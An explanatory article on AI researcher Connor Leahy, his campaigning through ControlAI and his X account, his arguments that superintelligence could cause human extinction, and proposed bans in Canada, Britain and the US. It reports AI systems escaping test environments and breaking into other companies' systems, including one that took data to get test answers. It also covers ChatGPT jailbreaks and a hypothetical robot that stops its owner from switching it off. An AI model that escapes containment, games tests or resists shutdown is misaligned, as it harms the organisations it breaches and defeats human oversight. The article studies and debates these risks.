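# Connor Leahy's X account (@NPCollapse) and his warnings of human extinction from AI

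## Connor Leahy, his X account and its audience

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. On X, where he posts as @NPCollapse, and in essays and interviews, he warns that AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people without knowing how to control them, and that this could end in human extinction. Since 2026 he has been US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit. On its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group says the danger is on a par with nuclear war and calls for a ban on developing such systems.

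Superintelligence goes beyond AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Leahy's opponents on X include accelerationists, who think people should develop AI as fast as possible. Many of them identify as e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", a movement that developed on X.

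### From open models to a campaign

Leahy started out building AI language models. In 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and at first withheld the full version. Leahy, then a student, trained a similar model from his dormitory room and partly reproduced GPT-2. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a chat server where volunteers set out to make an open counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2.

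They partly succeeded. At the end of 2020 the group released The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. GPT-Neo followed in March 2021, then GPT-J in June 2021 with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), then GPT-NeoX in February 2022 with 20 billion. When GPT-J came out, it was the largest open GPT-3-style model in the world. Anyone could download these models and build on them, and many startups did.

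This is an odd beginning for someone who now wants a ban. Conjecture, the company Leahy started next, says EleutherAI was also an early home for discussion of the risks from advanced AI built on language models, and that its founders always saw control as the core problem. A company has reasons to present its history as continuous, but the dates fit this account, since Leahy and Black founded the safety company about a month after GPT-NeoX came out. The timing doesn't show whether releasing the models was a good idea by Leahy's current standards.

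Conjecture opened in London in March 2022, with Gabriel Alfour as the third founder. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) listed venture backers including the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried. The founders chose to run a for-profit company with products on the market because they thought it would let them increase investment quickly. The team grew from four people in late 2021 to at least 22, most of whom joined in 2022.

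Conjecture was unusually blunt in reporting on its own work. In *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, the company wrote, "Reality does not grade on a curve." The staff judged their work against p(doom), the estimated probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and concluded that most of it had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They had not found a new way to make neural networks easier to interpret, or solved outer alignment (specifying a goal that captures what people want) or inner alignment (getting the trained system to adopt that goal). Their attempts at coordination had also failed to slow the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety.

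After two years, Conjecture's tone was more cheerful, but it similarly found that most of what it had tried had not worked. By then the company was aiming for what it called control, a narrower goal than alignment. The builders of a controlled system know what it can and cannot do, and it does exactly what they tell it to and nothing more. An aligned system would want what its users want, and the company considered building one a monumentally harder problem. Even if someone achieves control, the outcome still depends on who owns the system and whether anyone else is building one that does not obey.

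In a March 2026 essay titled "Conjecture: A Retrospective", Leahy wrote that the project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had already been advising.

Slow research explains part of the move. Conjecture's admissions ran against its own interest, so they are good evidence about the company. They are weaker evidence about alignment research in general, since a larger or luckier group might do better. Leahy also had doubts about work beyond his own firm. In a talk at MIT, he argued that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, would by default probably do more harm than good.

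The rest of the explanation is that Leahy thought technical research wasn't enough, however fast it went. While still working on Conjecture's technical plans, he wrote that a good outcome also required governance, and that he did most of his own governance work through ControlAI. He reasoned that if nothing stops reckless developers from building a machine that kills everyone, then everyone dies, no matter how good the careful developers' technical work is. A careful group could try to use its own powerful AI to stop all the others, which is called a "pivotal act", but Leahy dismissed that as immoral and a pipe dream. That leaves governments as the only actors who could stop reckless developers.

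The argument is strong if a reckless developer really could build such a machine, and most of the dispute about Leahy is over whether one could. It also assumes that governments can enforce a prohibition. Leahy granted that the political problems were hard but said he believed they could be solved. He cited inside information and experience that he could not fit into a short comment and that readers cannot check.

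Before he changed jobs in 2026, Leahy had been a public campaigner for about three years while running a research company. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked AI labs to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. That May he signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November he was a guest at the British government's first AI Safety Summit.

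### What Leahy writes and talks about

Other publications have reproduced few of Leahy's posts, but his essays and interviews are easy to find and cover more than extinction. He wrote *The Compendium* with Alfour and three other co-authors, and it gathers their main arguments about the race to build AGI. He also keeps a personal blog, *Expedition to the Far Lands*, for more esoteric subjects and ideas he is less sure of. Its first post, a kind of defence of mysticism, was titled "Mysticism 101, or: In defence of Natural Language DSLs" (a DSL is a programming language made for one purpose).

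An interview from September 2026, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, illustrates how his other interests connect with his warnings about AI. Leahy talked about falling birth rates, on which he said he was no expert, and about zoo animals that stop breeding in bad enclosures. He also discussed ideas that spread harm the way germs do. As an example, he said South Korean hospitals saw almost no anorexia until American psychiatrists ran a campaign to warn people about it. He then turned to dating apps and asked whether anyone had agreed to let a few companies take over something so central to human life. He asked the same about social media and then about AI, where he thinks the companies may be about to replace people altogether. In this account, extinction is the extreme case of a complaint about technology companies shared by many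 people who have never thought about superintelligence.

### Followers, views and the Coxon resignation

The account had about 28,600 followers in June 2026, a small number for a public campaigner. They included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; and Karpathy, who had backed Conjecture in 2022. Altman and Clark help run companies whose central project Leahy wants governments to outlaw. Following an account does not imply agreement, and nobody outside X can tell whether any of the four reads Leahy's posts. The follows show only that he has a channel to people who make the decisions he is trying to change.

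A thread by Jacob Coxon, who has a similar message, gives a sense of scale. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in seven posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the resignation post had over 110 million views within days. By 13 September, the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread at 169 million. The higher figure comes from a personal blog, but it is in line with the earlier one, and X displays view counts publicly.

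If each of Leahy's followers saw every post exactly once, he would need about 5,900 posts to collect that many views. The comparison is rough, since a popular post reaches far more people than its author's followers. But it rules out @NPCollapse as a major way, in terms of audience size, that the public hears about extinction risk.

Leahy had been saying much the same as Coxon for years before Coxon's thread spread so widely. Coxon was an insider giving up his job, but that cannot fully explain the attention he got. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, also resigned publicly over safety, in 2024. By paddo's reckoning, Coxon's thread drew 28 times as many views as Leike's, which would put Leike's at about six million. Coxon also had colleagues who backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly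 believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios judged that this made the warning far more explosive. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. Anthropic was also weeks away from an expected stock market listing, which gave journalists and investors another reason to pay attention. It is impossible to tell from a single case how much each of these factors mattered, but Leahy, who was outside the big companies and long known for his views, had none of them.

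The 169 million views do not represent 169 million people, because X adds to the count when a post appears on a user's screen and can count the same user more than once. Someone who scrolled past or came to jeer counts as much as someone who read all seven posts and changed their mind. Many did come to jeer; Axios reported that people widely treated Hubinger's post as either a communications gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. A view count is decent evidence that a message got in front of many people, but almost no evidence of whether they believed it or acted on it.

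Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say at the hearing how big the risk was. It seems likely that the thread helped Coxon get the chance to testify. Its effect on public opinion is much harder to judge, because Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction became a mainstream topic. Leahy's effect is hard to judge for the same reason, and also because his main work now is talking to lawmakers for ControlAI, which follower counts don't reflect.

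Leahy's widest reach may be outside X. The host of Modern CTO found him through a clip circulating on Instagram from a Nexus Institute conference on the apocalypse, held in an Amsterdam opera house. Leahy had come to talk about AI. By his account, he sat silent for over an hour while speakers at least twenty years older than him argued about politics, then told them that none of his friends had children and asked whether they knew how badly one has to abuse a mammal to get that result. The clip shows these remarks and doesn't mention AI, but it led to the interview, where about twenty minutes in he told an audience of software executives that AI might lead to human extinction.

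## Why Leahy expects superintelligence to end in extinction

Leahy doesn't think an AI would have to hate people to kill them all. It would be enough, in his view, for people to be in its way. He made most of the case for this in June 2023 to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, in Greenberg's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The fullest written version came from Leahy, Alfour and colleagues in *The Compendium* (2024), which they meant for readers with no knowledge of AI. In mid-2026 he went through it again for a German YouTube channel, in Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm"). The English text of that interview is a machine transcript, so its wording is approximate. Between them, the three contain six premises:

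1. Companies grow AI systems by training them, and cannot read the result well enough to know why a system does what it does (Greenberg's interview).
2. Training a system to behave in ways people approve of changes its usual behaviour but guarantees nothing about what it will do in other situations (Greenberg's interview).
3. The companies are racing to build AI that outdoes all of humanity at science, business, politics and war (the German interview), and their method needs more money and computers, not new ideas (*The Compendium*).
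4. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can do AI research too, and will quickly turn itself into superintelligence (*The Compendium*).
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system will disempower whoever is in its way (Greenberg's interview).
6. Learning to live safely alongside such systems would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and perhaps trillions of dollars, and there probably isn't time (*The Compendium*).

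Researchers can already check the premises about training, which describe the present, but those about self-improvement and what a superintelligence would do are forecasts.

### How much control the makers have

Leahy likes to compare AI with bridges. An engineer who knows the span and the wind can calculate how much steel a bridge needs and guarantee that it will stand. Nobody can do this for a neural network with billions of parameters, and its makers often learn what it can do only after they finish it. The Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024) later shortened the point to a slogan, "AI is grown, not written".

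When Greenberg objected that "no idea" overstated how little researchers know about these networks, Leahy settled on "basically no idea". In 2026 he cited an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside the company's AI. No scale exists for measuring this, so the figure is mainly useful as an admission of how little people understand.

Leahy has also become more pessimistic about how soon people could understand AI. In 2023 he guessed that the greatest physicists could figure out neural networks in about ten years if they gave up string theory. In 2026 he said that understanding or controlling AI would take decades, maybe fifty years with all the best scientists working on it. The guesses don't flatly contradict each other, since control is a bigger task than understanding, but he gave no reasoning for either number.

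Companies do shape how their systems behave with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they rate highly. Leahy argues that this leaves the important question open. He told Greenberg that ChatGPT could explain quite well what OpenAI wanted from it, but stopped behaving that way when someone typed in a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round the restrictions. OpenAI's staff had tried very hard to prevent this, but Twitter users jailbroke ChatGPT within two hours of its release.

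Jailbreaks are good evidence that the training is shallow, but they reveal little about whether a system has aims of its own, because it is the user who wants the forbidden output.

An incident from July 2026 comes closer to what Leahy fears. An OpenAI system got out of a closed test environment and took data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Leahy discussed the case in an August interview. According to the blogger Tee Ashby's summary of the interview, *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026), the system was struggling with a test and tried to get the answers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence*, the lawyer Katherine Forrest discusses several incidents in which models left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

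The incident supports two of the premises fairly directly. OpenAI had less control than it thought, and a system with a modest goal went after something useful that belonged to someone else. The incident has little bearing on the forecasts, because a system that can break into one company is still far from being able to overpower every government, and people at both companies were able to work out afterwards what had happened.

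It also doesn't establish the stronger claim that Ashby attributes to Leahy, that reinforcement learning produces systems which care only about reward and will lie, cheat and manipulate to get it. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem pretty nice. If today's systems were plainly the sociopaths Leahy describes, they would have had nothing to disagree about. But Leahy says training can make a system nice in ordinary use without determining anything deeper about the system, so seeing more of that niceness won't change his mind much.

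Paul Christiano's views support Leahy's case better than any single incident does. Christiano invented RLHF, once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he hopes AIs will find the solution themselves as they rapidly improve. Leahy and Christiano therefore agree about the state of the science but disagree about whether anyone should count on AIs to find the solution.

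### From losing control to dying out

In an old example, Leahy illustrates why a machine might resist its owners by describing a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot crashes through a wall and runs over the cats. When its owner reaches for the off button, the robot stops him because no coffee will arrive if he presses it, not because it has a will to live.

He told Greenberg that he now had a "much nicer argument", that nobody will press the button because companies' share prices depend on putting AI into everything. In the German interview he asked how anyone would pull the plug on Google, which has servers in many places, lawyers and security guards. This newer argument is easier to believe than the one about the robot because it relies on how companies already behave. But it also shows less, since a firm's reluctance to switch off a profitable product explains how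 a dangerous system might stay on, but not why it would be dangerous.

Leahy's coffee robot example is meant to explain why he expects extinction. It assumes a machine that pursues one goal and ignores everything else its owner might want. Greenberg objected that a really intelligent system would know its owner didn't mean it to run over the cats. Leahy agreed, but he doubts that the system would care, and says nobody can tell whether it would by looking at the numbers in its network.

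Leahy places the loss of human control well before extinction. In his account, AI first becomes so good at paid work that employers have no reason to hire people. Some people may remain for a while to maintain infrastructure until there are enough robots. It could take one year or twenty for everyone to die, but by then nobody could change the outcome. He dismisses a universal basic income because humans would have no way to tax a superintelligence, and the hope of new jobs by asking when anyone last hired a chimpanzee.

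Chimpanzees are an awkward example for Leahy because they still exist, even though they have no say over their future. *The Compendium*, which Leahy wrote with colleagues, has a similar problem. It compares AI's effect on people with the Holocene extinction, the wave of species losses that humans have caused, mostly without malice. But humans have also spared many species, some by indifference and some on purpose. Both comparisons give good reason to think the less intelligent party loses control, and only weaker reason to think it dies out. Several technical readers said this part of the document lacked detail, and Leahy and his colleagues replied that they were working on it.

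Leahy expects the worse result because people use a lot of land, food and energy that AIs could use for other purposes, and because they own nuclear weapons, which makes them a threat as well as an obstacle. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that a superintelligence would have no interest in exterminating people, just as people don't kill ants out of malice. Leahy replies that people do kill ants when they want to build a parking lot.

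He dislikes going into more detail than this. When Greenberg asked for a scenario, Leahy said that critics find one step that doesn't work and then reject the whole class of arguments, a game he called "futurist whack-a-mole". His complaint is fair, since any specific story about the future is probably wrong. But without a scenario, the step from powerlessness to death is the hardest part of his case to test. This may matter less for policy than it seems, because many people would want to prevent a permanent loss of control even if everyone survived it.

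### Why careful builders don't reassure him

Leahy rejects the argument that responsible people should build superintelligence before reckless ones do. Ashby quotes his reply: "superintelligence is not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary." In Leahy's view, a country that builds one gains nothing over its rivals, because nobody controls it. He told the German interviewer that having your own superintelligence doesn't protect you from someone else's, since yours will shoot you in the back as well.

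He gave a more careful argument in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a team has a research plan that would produce a superintelligence it can control. To carry out the plan, the team would have to learn an enormous amount about how intelligence works. Long before it could build a controlled superintelligence, it would learn from the same research how to build an uncontrolled one, which is much easier. The team might then build one by accident, or someone might leave with the knowledge or get it from the team's papers. One commenter summarized the essay as saying that a safe project needs either complete secrecy and control, a method with no technical overlap with the dangerous one, or a worldwide ban. Leahy considers only the ban realistic.

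Building a controlled superintelligence can't be easier than building just any superintelligence, because controlled ones are a subset. How much harder it is, and so how long the dangerous period between the two lasts, is an empirical question. Leahy asserts that the difference in difficulty is vast, but he doesn't show it.

A commenter disputed the idea that safety is always an extra burden. He wrote that anyone who wants a superintelligence to do something useful has to solve the control problem along the way. His example was GPT-3.5, which was not much more intelligent than GPT-3 but was far more useful because OpenAI had used RLHF to aim it at what people wanted. This is a real counterexample, but RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as the work gets more advanced.

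Another commenter, who appears to work at a leading AI company, argued that the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence if safe ones had far more computing power, because any advantage attackers have over defenders is limited. Others replied that the unsafe system might be the company's own, running undetected on the company's computers. I think the replies are more convincing, at least for now, because the defence works only if someone can tell which systems are safe, and Leahy's first premise is that nobody can do this.

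### His odds and dates

Leahy gives no overall probability of extinction. When asked for one in the German interview, he said he believes the problem is solvable if governments act, but that it's "probably game over soon" if they do nothing and AI starts to improve itself. He did estimate the chance that it's already too late for even an immediate halt to help. Within one answer, he started at 30 to 40%, dropped to between 10 and 20%, and finished on about 10%, so the figure is evidently intuitive.

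Leahy must have recorded the German interview in about June or July 2026, not in October 2025, the date given on the page that carries it. In the interview he has already shut down Conjecture and joined ControlAI, and he talks about the US government pulling Anthropic's Fable model from the market. The claim about 2027 comes from the headline of IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* (2026), and the year may be the editors' choice rather than his.

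| When | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2026 | Superintelligence within five years, probably in the earlier half (*KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*) | Open until about the end of 2028, or mid-2031 at the outside |
| June–July 2026 | A point of no return is "quite possible" within 18 months (*KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*) | Open for about another year |
| July 2026 | Loss of human control "by 2027" (IBTimes UK) | Less than a month left if it means before 2027 begins, about a year if it means during 2027 |
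| August 2026 | Two to three years until catastrophe (Ashby) | Open until August 2028 to August 2029 |

None of these predictions has come true or failed yet. Leahy's 18 months referred to the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help. He called this the point of no return only if it turns out to be as fast as he expects, a condition that headlines tend to omit. If it's slow, he said, "then it's not over yet".

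Some respected researchers also think superintelligence could arrive soon. Christiano told Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. As early as September, in Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion (rapid progress to AIs more competent than any human expert) before 2029. Erdil gives it about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040, which is in tension with Leahy's remark that few experts place superintelligence more than ten years away.

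Leahy is further from the typical view on the outcome. In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, the median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Even among people who chose to work on the danger, then, the typical respondent thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid both. Christiano is closer to Leahy, with a 50% chance that things end disastrously if development goes ahead at full speed, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Some of the difference may arise because Leahy's forecast assumes that nobody intervenes, while people who answer a survey about 2100 can allow for governments acting in time.

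### The case against expecting it

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, rejects an early premise of the argument. He wrote in September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. If he's right, there won't be such a system, so it hardly matters whether people could control one.

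In *The Compendium*, Leahy and colleagues respond that claims that AGI is impossible have no scientific basis, since nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, and that it is sensible to go by the trend, which is steeply upwards. But the lack of a theory also weakens their case, because nobody can show that more computing power will take the present method to superintelligence, or that a self-improving system won't run into some obstacle.

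So far, Leahy has been right, and early, about where the technology was going. In 2023 he told Greenberg that he expected the world to end through systems like AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to set itself tasks and carry them out. At the time AutoGPT mostly ran web searches while he approved each command, and he admitted that it was too weak to be dangerous. Three years later an AI agent could break into another company without anyone's approval. The trend may not continue to superintelligence, but Newport's argument depends on it never doing so while the companies keep trying. Leahy's requires only a serious chance that it will, and even Erdil, the more doubtful party in his debate with Kokotajlo, allows a one-in-five chance before 2029.

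Other sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but worry about a different danger. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Carl Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Leahy shares some of that fear, and in 2023 he described meeting people on Twitter who wanted to use AI to do as much harm as possible. People who mainly fear misuse want to control who has powerful AI and what they do with it. Leahy thinks this wouldn't help with a superintelligence, because it would be just as deadly in the hands of well-meaning people.

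Security experts in *Scientific American* drew a more modest lesson from the 2026 incidents, that AI needs tighter oversight. People have made most technologies safer by investigating failures and improving the next version, and the Hugging Face case fits that pattern well enough. Leahy accepts this method for present-day AI, and he thought it reasonable for the government to be able to take a model like Fable off the market. He thinks the method would fail with superintelligence, because a system capable enough to escape control is dangerous while it's still on a private server, before there is any product to recall. Oversight could still work if the last failures before that point are bad enough to alarm people and small enough to survive, but neither Leahy nor his critics can say whether they will be.

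## From a pause to a ban: what Leahy asks of governments

Leahy thinks every country should make it illegal to try to build a superintelligence, because a recall can't help with a system that is dangerous before anyone has released it. This ban would go much further than what he signed in 2023. In an August 2026 interview that Ashby summarized, he compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons.

### From six months to no end date

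The signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", a phrase quoted in a draft bill from Sanders's office (2026). If the labs didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The labs did not stop training, and the letter set no penalty for continuing.

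The one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May contained no prohibitions or deadlines, so the heads of AI companies could sign it along with their critics. This has made it useful to Leahy, who, like Alfour, quoted it to Canadian MPs in 2025 as a warning that came partly from the industry.

Around the time of the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Leahy was calling for a halt. A pause no longer satisfies him, probably because of how much scientific work *The Compendium* foresaw a year later. If the science needs fifty years, as he suggested in 2026, a six-month pause would provide one per cent of the time required.

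The ban Leahy now asks for could still end one day. At a hearing in April 2026, he described how governments license nuclear reactors (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). The designers write a detailed case for why the reactor is safe, and the regulator checks it before anyone may build. Nobody knows how to write such a case for a superintelligence, he said, though "generations of our greatest scientists" could make a lot of progress. A licensing law with this standard would therefore work as a ban until someone showed that building the system was safe, whereas the pause would have expired after six months.

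The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio set a similar condition when they called for a prohibition in 2025. They wanted it to stay in place until there was broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe, and strong public support. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, recalls in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that he was among more than 800 other prominent signatories.

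### What he told Canadian parliamentarians

Leahy made his requests in most detail to two committees in Ottawa. On 1 December 2025, while he still ran Conjecture, he and Alfour appeared before the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025), he asked Canada to do three things:

1. Recognise superintelligence publicly as a security threat that could cause human extinction.
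2. Start negotiating an international agreement to prohibit its development, and to restrict and monitor precursors such as recursive self-improvement.
3. Prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil.

Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, worried that Canada would fall behind if it slowed down and others did not. Alfour replied that Canada would lose nothing by stopping the development of superintelligence, because no country could control one. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked about the value of Canada's new AI safety institute, which tests advanced systems. Alfour replied that testing was important but had already produced enough worrying results to act on.

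The later questions in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* were more about what the two men wanted to stop. Abdelhaq Sari, another Liberal, asked whether they meant the development of AI or its use, since Canadians mostly use systems from abroad. Leahy said he enjoyed many current applications and wanted more powerful ones, but that the development of superintelligence had to stop. He wanted the law to hold developers, not users, liable for the harms that present systems do.

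Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois brought up an alternative that the committee had heard a week earlier from the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about extinction. The institute's head had said that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible and had proposed building an "off-switch", the technical and legal means for an international shutdown later. Leahy supported the idea of a stop button but said that nobody could safely wait for a superintelligence to appear, because its makers might not recognise it until too late.

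Thériault also asked how governments could restrict precursors. Alfour suggested preventing research programmes that aim at superintelligence, fitting every data centre with a kill switch, and limiting the open release of models, because nobody can recall a model once it has been released. The same is true of the models with which Leahy made his name at EleutherAI, which were far weaker than today's but are still available.

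In April 2026, Leahy appeared by video link before the Canadian Senate's committee on transport and communications as ControlAI's US Director. His first two requests were nearly the same, but the third replaced a ban on Canadian soil with a call for the government to monitor the threat and plan for it. He still told senators that trying to build a superintelligence should be illegal.

Senator Duncan Wilson thought it was already too late to contain AI. If one country stopped its companies, he said, the work would move somewhere else. Leahy answered by proposing what he calls a "trust-but-verify" regime. Each country would promise not to build a superintelligence and enforce the promise at home, and the members would use sanctions "or other means" against countries that didn't comply. He went further than most advocates of arms control do in public by saying that countries should reserve a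 right to self-defence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction. Only police forces and armies, he said, have the power to enforce a ban. He didn't say what evidence would justify an attack or who would judge it, which is a serious gap because the United States and China have both the leading AI companies and nuclear weapons.

Senator Paula Simons put her questions to the other witness, the law professor Emily Laidlaw, explaining that she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The chair said he needed a blood pressure pill. Laidlaw agreed that there should be some no-go zones for AI, but she did not expect broad international cooperation. She preferred that like-minded countries pass compatible laws requiring companies to assess and manage risks, which those countries could begin doing without China's agreement.

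### The British and American bills

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, prepared with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict its precursors and start the country negotiating an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel took it to Parliament in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and these usually have little chance of becoming law without government backing, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Members often propose them to raise awareness.

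According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the British bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Breaking the ban would be a new criminal offence.

Sobel and ControlAI had already proposed a more modest measure, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that a kill switch had its limits and that superintelligence was the deeper problem.

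The American bill is much broader. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The sponsors gave their reasons in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies, and the same three companies' promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards.

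*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a separate pause on all advanced AI development, which would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls.

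Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

ControlAI's account of its American work doesn't name the Act. In it, ControlAI calls for legislation that prohibits superintelligence and stresses that it is a strictly non-partisan group. Leahy's evidence in Canada suggests he would welcome the Act's ban and its search for international agreements, which are close to what he requested. It also suggests he would be less keen on the general pause, since he assured MPs that he wanted to keep moving towards more powerful applications. ControlAI opposes another of Sanders's ideas, a moratorium on new AI data centres, because it wouldn't deal with the extinction risk.

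The Act has not become law. It was unlikely from the start to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and if it doesn't pass by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether a ban would work

Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that AI already in use has the traits the Act would prohibit. The sponsors' summary supports him because it treats any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks as superintelligence, a definition that includes AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The bill would also prohibit systems with what Casar calls precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans, which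 current models have shown.

Leahy's own definition largely avoids this objection. He told MPs that superintelligence means AI more competent than all humans at all relevant tasks and able to act beyond human control, and he told senators that no such system exists yet. The British bill is similarly narrow. But a narrow definition is hard to enforce in time, because a prosecutor would have to show that a system could overpower the authorities, which by Leahy's account even its makers may not know. This is why he and Alfour emphasize precursors. The objection applies to precursors, however, because they include AI that helps to build better AI, which companies already use. The American bill also covers precursors, and the characteristics it uses to define them include a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call.

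Others object that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI. Daniel Castro, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in a statement from ITIF (2026) that such AI could speed up medicine and research and lower costs for families. Leahy answers that an uncontrolled superintelligence would benefit nobody and that work on other AI could continue. He compares it with nuclear power, which he says became safe and useful through decades of regulation. This is a good defense of a narrow ban, but a weaker defense of the American bill, whose pause would also stop useful models that are far from superintelligent.

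The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, is closer to Leahy than his opposition to the bill suggests. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) writes that a pause may be needed, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He rejects a ban that is permanent and that one country imposes alone. Leahy's conditional version would meet the objection to permanence, at least in theory.

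Leahy himself gave many of the reasons to doubt that a ban could be verified. He told MPs that uranium ore is bulky and that centrifuges are hard to build and visible from space, whereas a superintelligence would probably be a computer file that nobody could ever delete. Export controls on software have a poor record. He had once asked someone at a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers, and was told that it couldn't because nobody there knew where they all were; an outside inspector would presumably know even less.

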